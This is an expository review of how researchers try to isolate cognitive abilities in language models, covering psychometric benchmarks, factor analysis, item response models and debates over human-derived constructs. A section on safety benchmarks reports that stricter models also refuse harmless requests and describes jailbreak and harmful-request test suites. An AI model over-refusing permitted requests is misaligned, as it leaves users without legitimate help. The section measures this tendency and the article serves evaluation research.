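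One weakness can lower scores in several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues partly blame GPT-4's low reading and writing score on its small context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and imprecise working memory. They add that GPT-5's better handling of long texts shows up in its reading score, even though the two models score the same on working memory with text.

Some tasks also leave room for compensation. One visual working memory question is who took credit for levitating a character in the film *Wicked*. A model that has read a plot summary could answer without watching the film. A long-term storage question is what the user discussed with someone yesterday. A model whose context window still contains that conversation could look up the answer without having stored anything. The definition lets testers choose the exact tests, so they have to rule out these shortcuts themselves.

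### Clinical tests for language models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, turned three established psychological tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition:

| Test | Target ability | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | Abstract reasoning | Completes a 3 × 3 pattern, made of shapes in an image or strings of characters in text |
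| Spatial Working Memory | Updating and using information | Opens boxes to find hidden tokens without repeating useless moves |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Cognitive flexibility | Infers a sorting rule from feedback and notices when it changes |

They ran ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected scores from small groups of people.

In the original box test, people must remember which boxes they have opened. Haznitrama and colleagues instead gave the models the full record of their moves at every turn, so that the models would not have to hold information but would still have to update and use it. They checked the change on 11 people, whose average score rose from 0.900 without the record to 0.981 with it, so remembering the moves had been most of the difficulty for people.

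The score combines progress with care:

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A model that finds six of eight tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

Several models scored near zero on the hardest image version, even with the record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to hold the information, while models struggle to use information they already have. For GPT-5, at least, the main difficulty was probably reading the image. In their results, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text added nothing new about the boxes. If GPT-5 had been unable to update and use the information, it should have failed with the text as well.

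Stronger models' errors came mostly from losing track of the boxes, for instance by reopening one they had found empty. Weaker models more often named boxes that did not exist or gave answers the program could not read. Naming a non-existent box and reopening an empty one both lower the score, but Haznitrama and colleagues also report the kinds of error separately.

Models did better with text than with images on all three tests. The researchers conclude that this is a property of the models rather than the tasks. The box test supports that conclusion, because the format made no significant difference to people. The matrices are less convincing evidence. People scored about 81% on the image puzzles in an earlier study, but only 43–44% on the text puzzles, which use different rules, such as an even number of vowels. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence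 because that ability doesn't depend on the medium. Even if they do, the two sets can differ in difficulty and in their auxiliary demands.

Harder versions also lowered the models' scores, but they changed more than the target demand. The hard box test has 12 boxes instead of 8, two kinds of token instead of one, and a limit of 144 guesses instead of 64. The model may therefore have to read a much longer record of moves.

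The answer format could change which model scored higher. On the text matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% with multiple choice and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write the missing string, Claude's score fell to 38.5% and GPT-5's rose to 60.5%.

If the tests isolate their target abilities, each should correlate with other tests of the same ability. The image matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 and at only 0.09 with average performance on general benchmarks. This is the right pattern, but the 0.87 comes from only six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The box test correlated at 0.43 with a test of answering questions about long passages, and card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, but neither result was statistically significant. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the comparison tests rely less on the target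 abilities.

NeuroCognition's overall score, by contrast, correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. The researchers present this as evidence of validity. It suggests that the overall score tracks general capability, but a benchmark of separate abilities needs evidence that its parts measure different things. Results from ten models provide little evidence of that.

### Easy questions with many demands

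*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tries to isolate abilities with questions that are easy for people. In a pilot set of 500 questions, the researchers found that broad categories often mixed several skills in one question. They switched to narrower categories and required each new question to target a single sub-ability. At least three of four people had to solve it without tools. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants.

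The best five of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. Across all 18, an AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

One question in the colour identification category shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, separated by semicolons. The answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". To get it, a model must:

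1. find the words on the sign and tell them apart
2. count to the third letter of each
3. identify that letter's colour
4. keep the five colours in order
5. use the required separator.

Most adults do all of this with little effort, so they can overlook that the question tests more than colour identification. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, whether finding a word, counting to the right letter or identifying its colour, it has 15 chances to slip and will get the whole answer right only about 86% of the time. People find a task easy when they can reliably do everything it requires, but it may still require several abilities, some of which may be hard for a machine.

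The benchmark's results support this. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. People did very well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest categories. Kelly and colleagues compared somewhat different sets of questions for people and models, so only the order of the categories is meaningful.

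The 73% figure does not measure impurity, because vision is the target in 204 of the questions. A model that miscounts objects in a counting question has failed at the intended ability. Impurity is a concern mainly for the 112 questions that also include an image but belong to other categories, such as spatial or commonsense reasoning.

The variants provide better evidence of hidden demands. Reviewers checked that all four variants in a family had the same logic and similar difficulty, so a model that lacked the ability they shared should tend to fail all four. But when one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually confined to a single variant. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 in 324 for the other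 three combined. It must have demanded something the others did not, although the reviewers had seen no such difference.

More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped questions into families of four and measured how often a model answered every question in a family correctly four times each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by 3.1 on vision tasks.

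The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably makes such weaknesses look more common than they are in everyday use. They kept a question only if at least one model in their trial group had failed it at least once, and they didn't require the failure to involve the target ability. A question that models failed because of the layout of a picture could pass this filter as easily as one that exposed a real gap in reasoning. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the filter did not target them directly, but they may share many of the trial models' weaknesses.

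## Statistical studies across many models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tasks. Two benchmarks correlate if the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

Public leaderboards hold scores for thousands of models, and a model can answer 10,000 questions without fatigue, so random error matters less than in human studies. But many models are closely related, and most of their abilities improve together as models grow.

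### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The analysis found three correlated factors, which the researchers named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together they explained 82% of the variance in scores, but the factor model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models.

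Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected to find four abilities, based on the same theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but the four-factor model gave negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. However, nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, whose questions all have four options, so part of the general factor may be skill with that format.

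*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. Among 77 models from 21 families, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Haznitrama and colleagues later found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

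On the benchmarks that developers usually report, one number captures most of the differences between models. That number does not necessarily measure a single ability, because a general factor can also arise when different tests draw on overlapping processes, as process overlap theory proposes for people.

### Two abilities in one item

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response models start from single questions, so they can show that different parts of a benchmark depend on different abilities. With two abilities, the compensatory version is:

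P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

P is the probability that a model answers the item correctly, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each. A higher d makes the item easier for every model. An ability of 0 is typically average for the models in the sample.

Suppose θ₁ is reasoning and θ₂ is knowledge. Model A is good at reasoning and average in knowledge, and model B is the reverse. Both items in the table have d = 0.

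| | Abilities (θ₁, θ₂) | Item 1: a = (1.5, 1.0) | Item 2: a = (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Model B | (0, 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For item 1, the sum in the formula is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for A and 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 for B, so the two models have the same chance of success. Adding items that depend on the two abilities in the same ratio would not help distinguish them. For example, an item with a = (3, 2) depends more strongly on both abilities, but A and B would tie again. Item 2 separates them because it depends mostly on knowledge.

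The researcher knows none of these values in advance. A program estimates the models' abilities and the items' weights together, from a table of which models got which items right. Rotating the abilities and the weights by the same angle leaves every prediction unchanged, so the program needs further assumptions to fix the directions of the two axes. It also can't name the abilities, so the researcher has to look at which items depend on each dimension and decide what to call it.

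### Safety scores that depend on reasoning

Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For example, the correlation was 0.79 for a benchmark that measures how well replies suit human preferences. The researchers warned that developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, September 2026) looks for task impurity question by question. The researchers fitted a multidimensional item response model to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks containing more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten belong to a safety suite. The fitting procedure used no information about this division, but it produced two main dimensions that matched it.

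Most benchmarks aligned with their intended dimension, but several in the safety suite did not, or did so only in part:

- **BBQ** tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. It aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who and answer from the evidence.
- **WMDP** covers knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Refusing or failing to provide it counts as success, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can look as safe as one that knows a lot and refuses to share it.
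- **WildJailbreak** mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, which are there to catch models that refuse too often. The harmful requests aligned more with safety and the harmless ones more with reasoning.
- **HarmBench** tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, aligned with safety much less than the others did.

The two main dimensions were reasoning and safety, which is unsurprising because Ai2 chose benchmarks of both. They reappeared whenever the researchers repeated the analysis, which shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but not that other models or benchmarks would give the same result. The finding about BBQ has independent support from a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, in which BBQ had the second-highest loading on the reasoning factor, even though the models were much older.

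Even so, a correlation across models doesn't prove that poor reasoning causes mistakes on BBQ. The developers of the strongest reasoners may also do more to train their models against stereotypes. Rewriting the questions to test the same stereotypes with less to keep track of would help separate the two explanations.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. They fitted several item response models to four fifths of the results from 81 AI models on 398 items, then tested how well each fitted model predicted the remaining fifth. They report log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The last column below converts log-loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each item response model assigned to the actual results.

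| Item response model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two dimensions | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |

Several dimensions clearly predict better than one, in line with what Ai2 found for the copyright questions. But about 70% of the improvement from the first row to the last comes from allowing a minimum chance of passing, which requires no second ability. Comparing only those two rows therefore overstates the evidence against a single tendency.

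In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Stricter models refused harmful requests more often, but they also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

The three factors also match how the benchmarks are scored. A language model judges the replies in all four benchmarks of refusal strictness. Both benchmarks of contextual harm use string matching, which looks for particular phrases in the reply. The two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scorers. A shared scoring method can create a factor, just as a shared response key can in tests of people. This is a particular concern for contextual harm because one of its two benchmarks, AdvBench, tests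 refusal of harmful requests and might have been expected to fall in the strictness group. Scoring all eight benchmarks the same way would show whether the three factors remain.

### Psychological tasks in text form

The benchmarks in these studies are mostly mixtures, so they may not be good material for finding separate abilities. In *CogBattery*, Hou and colleagues instead gave 54 open models text versions of 13 tasks from psychology. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. The researchers put the tasks into five groups according to their origins:

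| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span, n-back, operation span |
| Cognitive control | Stroop, flanker, go/no-go |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list, rejecting words related to a list, remembering who said something |
| Social reasoning | False beliefs, beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence, betting on one's answers |

For each task, they compared the models with published human data, mostly the records of individual participants. No people took the text versions, so a difference between models and people could come from the test takers or from the changes to the tasks.

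One major change is that the material often stays visible to the model. In the digit span task, people repeat a series of digits from memory, whereas a model still has the digits in its input. With nine digits, models got 75% of the series right and people got 33%. With three digits in reverse order, models got 61% right and people got 96%. Models could do the forward task mostly by copying, but they still had to rearrange the digits in the backward task.

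The word-list learning task changed in a similar way. People recalled 7.2 of 16 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 words in each later round. Models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and did not improve. Hou and colleagues reject the conclusion that models have an excellent memory but can't learn, because the list remained available to the models throughout.

The text versions also have no time limits. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for one colour and hold back for another. They wrongly pressed on 21% of the trials where they should have held back, but none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters made this mistake. People have to respond quickly, which makes it hard to stop a press they are already preparing. Without a time limit, a model only has to apply a rule, so the text version probably removes much of the need for inhibition.

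Other tasks kept more of their difficulty. In the Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour. Models' accuracy fell from 93% when the word and the label matched to 56% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. The gap between the nine largest models and people was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

In the 2-back task, both models and people said "match" more often to lures than to other letters that did not match. But models also said "match" to 33% of those other letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who checked only for the lure effect would have concluded that models behave like people.

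### Bets that follow the label

In the betting task, a model decides whether a string of letters follows a hidden set of rules, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. A test taker that can tell when it is right should bet more on its correct answers. But 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, classified 87% of the strings correctly and always bet one sweet.

To check whether these models really could not tell when they were right, Hou and colleagues reran the task with 51 of the models, using the letters A and B for the bets, and then swapped what the letters meant. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whether it stood for the high bet or the low one. Only seven reliably switched letters to keep betting the same amount. Most of the constant betting therefore reflected a preference for a label rather than a judgement about the answer.

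The way confidence was measured also affected the results. In another task, models answered two-option questions and rated their confidence in words or numbers. The researchers calculated how often a model gave a correct answer a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Models averaged 0.57 and people 0.71. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, the average rose to 0.76 for the 41 models with enough usable data. They set this cutoff after seeing the results, but a looser one that admitted 48 models still gave about 0.71. For many models, the probabilities thus contained information about which answers were right that was missing from the stated confidence.

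### Gates that are easy to pass

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the differences between models and people remained among models that could do the basic task. To qualify, a model had to beat chance on an easy condition, separate targets from other items, or get half of the easiest items right, depending on the task.

When only the 21 models that passed were counted, the difference between models and people in rejecting words related to a list fell from 0.29 to 0.06, which means that much of the difference came from models that couldn't do the task. In the 2-back task, the excess of false alarms hardly changed when only the 32 models that passed were counted. In the flanker task, the drop in performance caused by conflicting symbols was larger among the models that passed, at 0.38 instead of 0.13, probably because a model that guesses does about as badly with or without a conflict.

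These gates are weak, however. With many trials, a model can beat chance while still doing badly. Of the 32 models that passed the n-back gate, 19 had a balanced accuracy below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The Stroop gate used trials on which the word and the colour label matched, so a model could pass by reading the word and ignoring the instruction. Hou and colleagues accept that passing their gates doesn't establish comprehension. Hu and Lewis's n-back practice session is more demanding.

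### Cognitive groups and random groups

If names such as "working memory" describe real abilities of models, scores on two working memory tasks should be related in a way that the models' general level doesn't fully explain. To test this, Hou and colleagues calculated one score per task for every model.

The first principal component accounted for 39.23% of the variance and correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of model size, so size alone predicts about 64% of the differences between models on this component. When the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component still accounted for 27%, so size doesn't fully explain what the tasks have in common. The factor corresponding to the second component changed considerably depending on which model families were in the sample.

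They then tried to predict the scores of families they had left out. To predict n-back, for instance, they used the first component of the other 12 tasks, then added the family's scores on digit span and operation span. Across all the tasks, adding scores from the same group reduced the error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the groups may not have helped.

For comparison, they tried all 600,600 ways of dividing 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two. Of these groupings, 14.62% predicted the scores at least as well as the cognitive one. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they rule out chance.

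A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so Hou and colleagues added a positive control. They simulated 100 sets of scores in which tasks from the same group belonged together about as strongly as in one of the human datasets. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the true one, so the comparison with random groupings would probably have detected groups of that strength. The 95% interval was much less sensitive and excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations.

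Digit span and n-back scores correlated at only 0.08 across models, compared with 0.32 across people. The models' scores on both tests were highly reliable, so random error is also unlikely to explain the result.

A better explanation may be that the text versions no longer require the abilities the groups are named after. When the digits stay visible, digit span needs little working memory, so there is less reason to expect it to correlate with n-back. Grouping the tasks by response format reduced the error by 4.6%, slightly more than the cognitive groups did, but this reduction was also within the range expected by chance.

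Hou and colleagues limit their conclusion to these 13 text tasks. They say the result doesn't show that the cognitive groups are equivalent to random ones or that models lack the abilities. They tested no closed models and did not check whether the published tasks had appeared in training data. In the dataset of 345 people that shares five of the tasks, correlations between tasks from the same group were on average 0.16 higher than other correlations. The models showed no such pattern, but the difference between people and models could be due to chance.

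### Why models are a poor sample

Factor analysis works best with many test takers who vary independently, but models often descend from one another. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree of models from their responses to prompts. Without using release dates, it largely recovers the real history, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. For comparison, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses PhyloLM, a method that infers ancestry from just the first four characters of a model's replies.

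Models from the same family add less information to a study than unrelated models do. Suppose a study tests 100 models, ten from each of ten families, and scores within a family correlate at 0.7. By a standard formula for clustered samples, the 100 models provide as much information for estimating an average as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 14, independent models. Treating them as 100 independent models makes the result look much more certain than it is.

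Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models to 591 by removing those with similar scores or names. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave similar results, which suggests that near-copies were not responsible for the general factor. But models with different names can still come from the same base model. Hou and colleagues account for shared origins more directly by leaving out whole families when they test predictions and resampling families rather than single models when they calculate uncertainty.

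Even unrelated model families train on much of the same public text. If a common collection of web pages contains both history questions and programming exercises, models trained on more of it may improve at both. Scores on history and programming benchmarks will then correlate, even if the benchmarks require different abilities.

Differences in model size can also make tasks correlate. If scores on two tasks each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate in a sample of children aged 4 to 14, because older children know more words and run faster. That would not mean that vocabulary and running depend on one ability.

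Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of language puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. When he added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the 100% limit, no single factor dominated. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

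His own results suggest a different cause, though. When he used the rescaled scores but left size out of the analysis, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling must therefore have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference to the shares. All three factors also still correlated with size. A general factor can depend partly on the scale of the scores, which the researcher chooses before the analysis.

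A general factor that is linked to model size may still reflect a real ability that many tasks require and that larger models have more of. It may instead reflect separate abilities that all grow with size, and data from models of very different sizes can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing models of the same size trained on different data would be a better test, because differences in size could no longer make their scores rise together.

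Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard item response tools were made for human testing, whereas AI studies have fewer test takers, far more items, and abilities that often fall into clusters. When a study has few models, an item may by chance separate the strong ones from the weak ones perfectly. The program then keeps increasing the item's weight, as if it were an ideal question.

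Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how misleading such weights can be. They split their models in half, picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest weights in one half, and estimated those items' weights again in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their original weight. When they added assumptions that discouraged extreme values, the figure rose to 68%. So even with close to 200 models, an item may appear to measure an ability well partly because of which models are in the sample.

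## Arguments over whether single abilities should be isolated in machines

Hou and colleagues found that grouping 13 text tasks by human abilities such as "working memory" predicted language models' scores no more reliably than many random groupings did. Designers may therefore be trying to isolate abilities that machines don't have in that form. Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own categories of ability. Others would measure whole tasks, or rank models without naming the ability behind the ranking.

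### Explaining failures and predicting new ones

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty so that developers can diagnose a system's weaknesses precisely, which helps explain its failures and guide improvements. They also consider tests of real work essential before anyone deploys a system. Those tests inform the decision to deploy and help predict economic effects.

Suppose an assistant reads scanned invoices, adds up the amounts on each, and gets half of the totals right. A company could reject the assistant on that score alone. But the score doesn't show whether reading or adding was the weaker step, so the company can't use it to predict how well the assistant will do when suppliers start sending typed invoices that it can always read.

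Tests that mix several abilities can also explain and predict performance. Zhou and colleagues predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks from demand labels on ordinary, mixed items. Their method needed items with different demands, but no item had to be pure. Experiments that change one demand at a time also explain failures on impure tasks. The argument therefore supports identifying each item's demands and varying them separately, and pure tasks are only one way to do this.

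Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI wants tests of whole jobs as well as tests that isolate an ability. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), his favourite example of the first kind is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. He also asks how well reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, carries over to unfamiliar tasks. For that he wants tests "otherwise not confounded with reasons AI might be bad at them", which amounts to removing auxiliary demands. These are his own views, and posts in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter don't necessarily represent the organisation.

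### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. Psychologists choose and score a test's items by analysing answers from a particular population, so the same score may mean something different outside that population.

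The technical requirement is measurement invariance. Test takers with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model of one item,

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

the baseline, the loading and the spread of the noise must all be the same in both groups.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem using a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the differences in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%.

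However, the 100 runs all came from one model, GPT-4, and differ only because it chooses its words partly at random, whereas the 470 people differ in personality. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the small changes between attempts might not follow the five personality traits either, and that would not make the questionnaire invalid for that person. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 items did not vary. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Comparing many separately trained models would be closer to the human case, but they point out that nobody has established what a representative sample of models is.

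They also argue, independently of this example, that many comparisons between models and people could hardly have counted against the claim that models have a personality. Human averages on the questionnaire range from about 2.9 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, depending on the trait. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that always answers "agree a little" gets 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, it averages 3 and looks human. If a model's average is far from the human one, a defender of the claim can say that it has a different personality.

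In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts (0.47 for sexism and racism, for example), but their correlations with behaviour were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity.

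All these correlations are imprecise because there are so few models, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.8. The answers were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

The study is weak evidence against ability tests, because it used questionnaires about attitudes. A model may reject sexist statements because its developers trained it to, but a 3-back test measures how well it does a task, not what it says about its memory. The study does suggest that correlations between tests are not enough to validate them, because two tests can correlate as theory predicts while neither predicts what a model does elsewhere.

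### What a system achieves and how it does so

Burnell and colleagues respond to worries about human categories by saying that their taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish and makes no claim about how. For example, a system that searches its notes to recall last week's meeting still counts as recalling it. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will have processes people lack.

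The reply works well for single tasks, but less well for faculties such as memory. A "memory" score combines several tasks, and the label is useful only if results on some of them help predict results on others. That depends on how abilities cluster in machines, which human data can't establish. The reply also gives up part of what isolation was supposed to provide, which is a way to explain failures. A developer who says that an agent failed because of poor memory is making a causal claim that a description of achievements alone can't support.

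In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf recommend starting with human abilities and revising the categories as researchers learn how models work. They also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it uses a different method from people. On their view, a model can add if it has its own general procedure for addition, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums. The method matters because it determines how widely the model succeeds, and new items can often test that. For example, a table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries but wouldn't help with four-digit numbers.

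Critics of using human tests on AI often still want to isolate abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed using psychologists' methods to build new tests for AI, partly because developers who know the tasks in a human intelligence test can program a general solution to them. Sühr and colleagues similarly call for new constructs that capture how models differ from one another.

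Finding such constructs could take a long time. Psychologists began proposing in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory. According to Sühr and colleagues, it took decades of experiments to gather evidence that the two are distinct but connected. AI models change so quickly that a category might be out of date before researchers validate it.

### When an auxiliary demand excuses a failure

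Millière and Rathkopf distinguish a system's performance, which is how well it does on a task, from its competence, which they define as its computational capacity to meet the task's standard under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers readily suspect that a model has passed a test without having the ability, but seldom that it has failed despite having it.

The causes of such failures include auxiliary demands, limits on how much a model can compute before answering, and interference inside the model. For example, a small network can learn a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and still make mistakes because answers it memorised earlier interfere with it.

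Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The explicit judgment required in Hu and Frank's grammar test meets both conditions. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better, and judging sentences explicitly is not the same as being sensitive to grammar.

The shuffled-alphabet puzzles are a harder case. Lewis and Mitchell took models' poor results as evidence that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues attributed the results to trouble with counting. Millière and Rathkopf think Webb and colleagues could be right. They note that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but can look back at it as they go. Whether following an unfamiliar order is part of analogical reasoning or only a tool for it depends on how one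 defines the ability, so researchers could disagree about this even if they agreed about every score.

If a defender could always blame a failure on some other demand of the task, no failure could count against a claim of ability. Claims about ability under "ideal conditions" are open to this problem. Given unlimited time, a program can solve a sudoku by trying every way of filling in the grid, and the same method works for any puzzle with a finite number of possible answers that the program can check. A claim of ability is informative only if it specifies the conditions, such as how much text the model may write, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets.

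An excuse for a model's poor results should also be testable. If counting is the obstacle in the alphabet puzzles, printing each letter's position should improve results, models that count well should outperform otherwise similar models, and adding the same counting to an easy analogy should make it harder. If these predictions fail, the poor results again count as evidence against the ability. A defender may then blame a different demand of the task, but has to test that explanation as well.

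Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which an excuse for language models' poor performance held up when tested. In an earlier study, people had outperformed models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than those the people had seen. If the examples had made no difference, the lack of guidance would not have explained the earlier result.

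Researchers should hold people and models to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an exaggerated idea of human competence. A researcher does this when they dismiss people's grammatical errors as lapses but treat a model's errors as proof that it doesn't know the grammar.

Even when there is good evidence that a model failed a test because of an ability the test wasn't meant to measure, the cause may not matter to a user. A model that reasons well by analogy but always miscounts will still fail every puzzle that requires counting. The cause matters more to the developer, who would otherwise try to fix the wrong ability.

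### Measuring whole tasks

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality, meaning how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, instead of looking for an underlying trait called intelligence. Measuring generality doesn't require evaluators to assume that intelligence is a real property or that a fixed set of tasks captures it. As evidence, Dhar and colleagues compare scores on ARC-AGI with LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers, and find that models that do better on one don't necessarily do better on the other.

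They first define generality as a system's expected score across the tasks in its environment. Later they argue that an average isn't enough, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore propose a second measure:

generality = 1 / spread of success across levels of difficulty

A small spread means that the system solves easy tasks reliably and stops at a clear point.

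The formula favours weak systems when used alone. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of 3.5. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.3 and a generality of 0.43. The first system's generality score is eight times as high, even though the second can do everything the first can and much more. The measure makes sense only alongside another that shows the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

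A single scale of difficulty also hides differences between abilities. A legal question may be harder than a logic puzzle for one model and easier for another. Success will then decline unevenly as difficulty increases, and the spread in results will show that the decline is uneven but not why.

Like the proponents of process overlap theory, Dhar and colleagues point out that correlations between tasks may come from overlapping demands. This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from the correlations, but narrower abilities still matter because a developer would want to know which demands overlap.

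Whole-task scores depend on the choice of tasks. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give about a tenth of the error of one. This assumes that evaluators draw the tasks at random from those that matter. Adding questions to the existing tasks can't make up for missing kinds of work.

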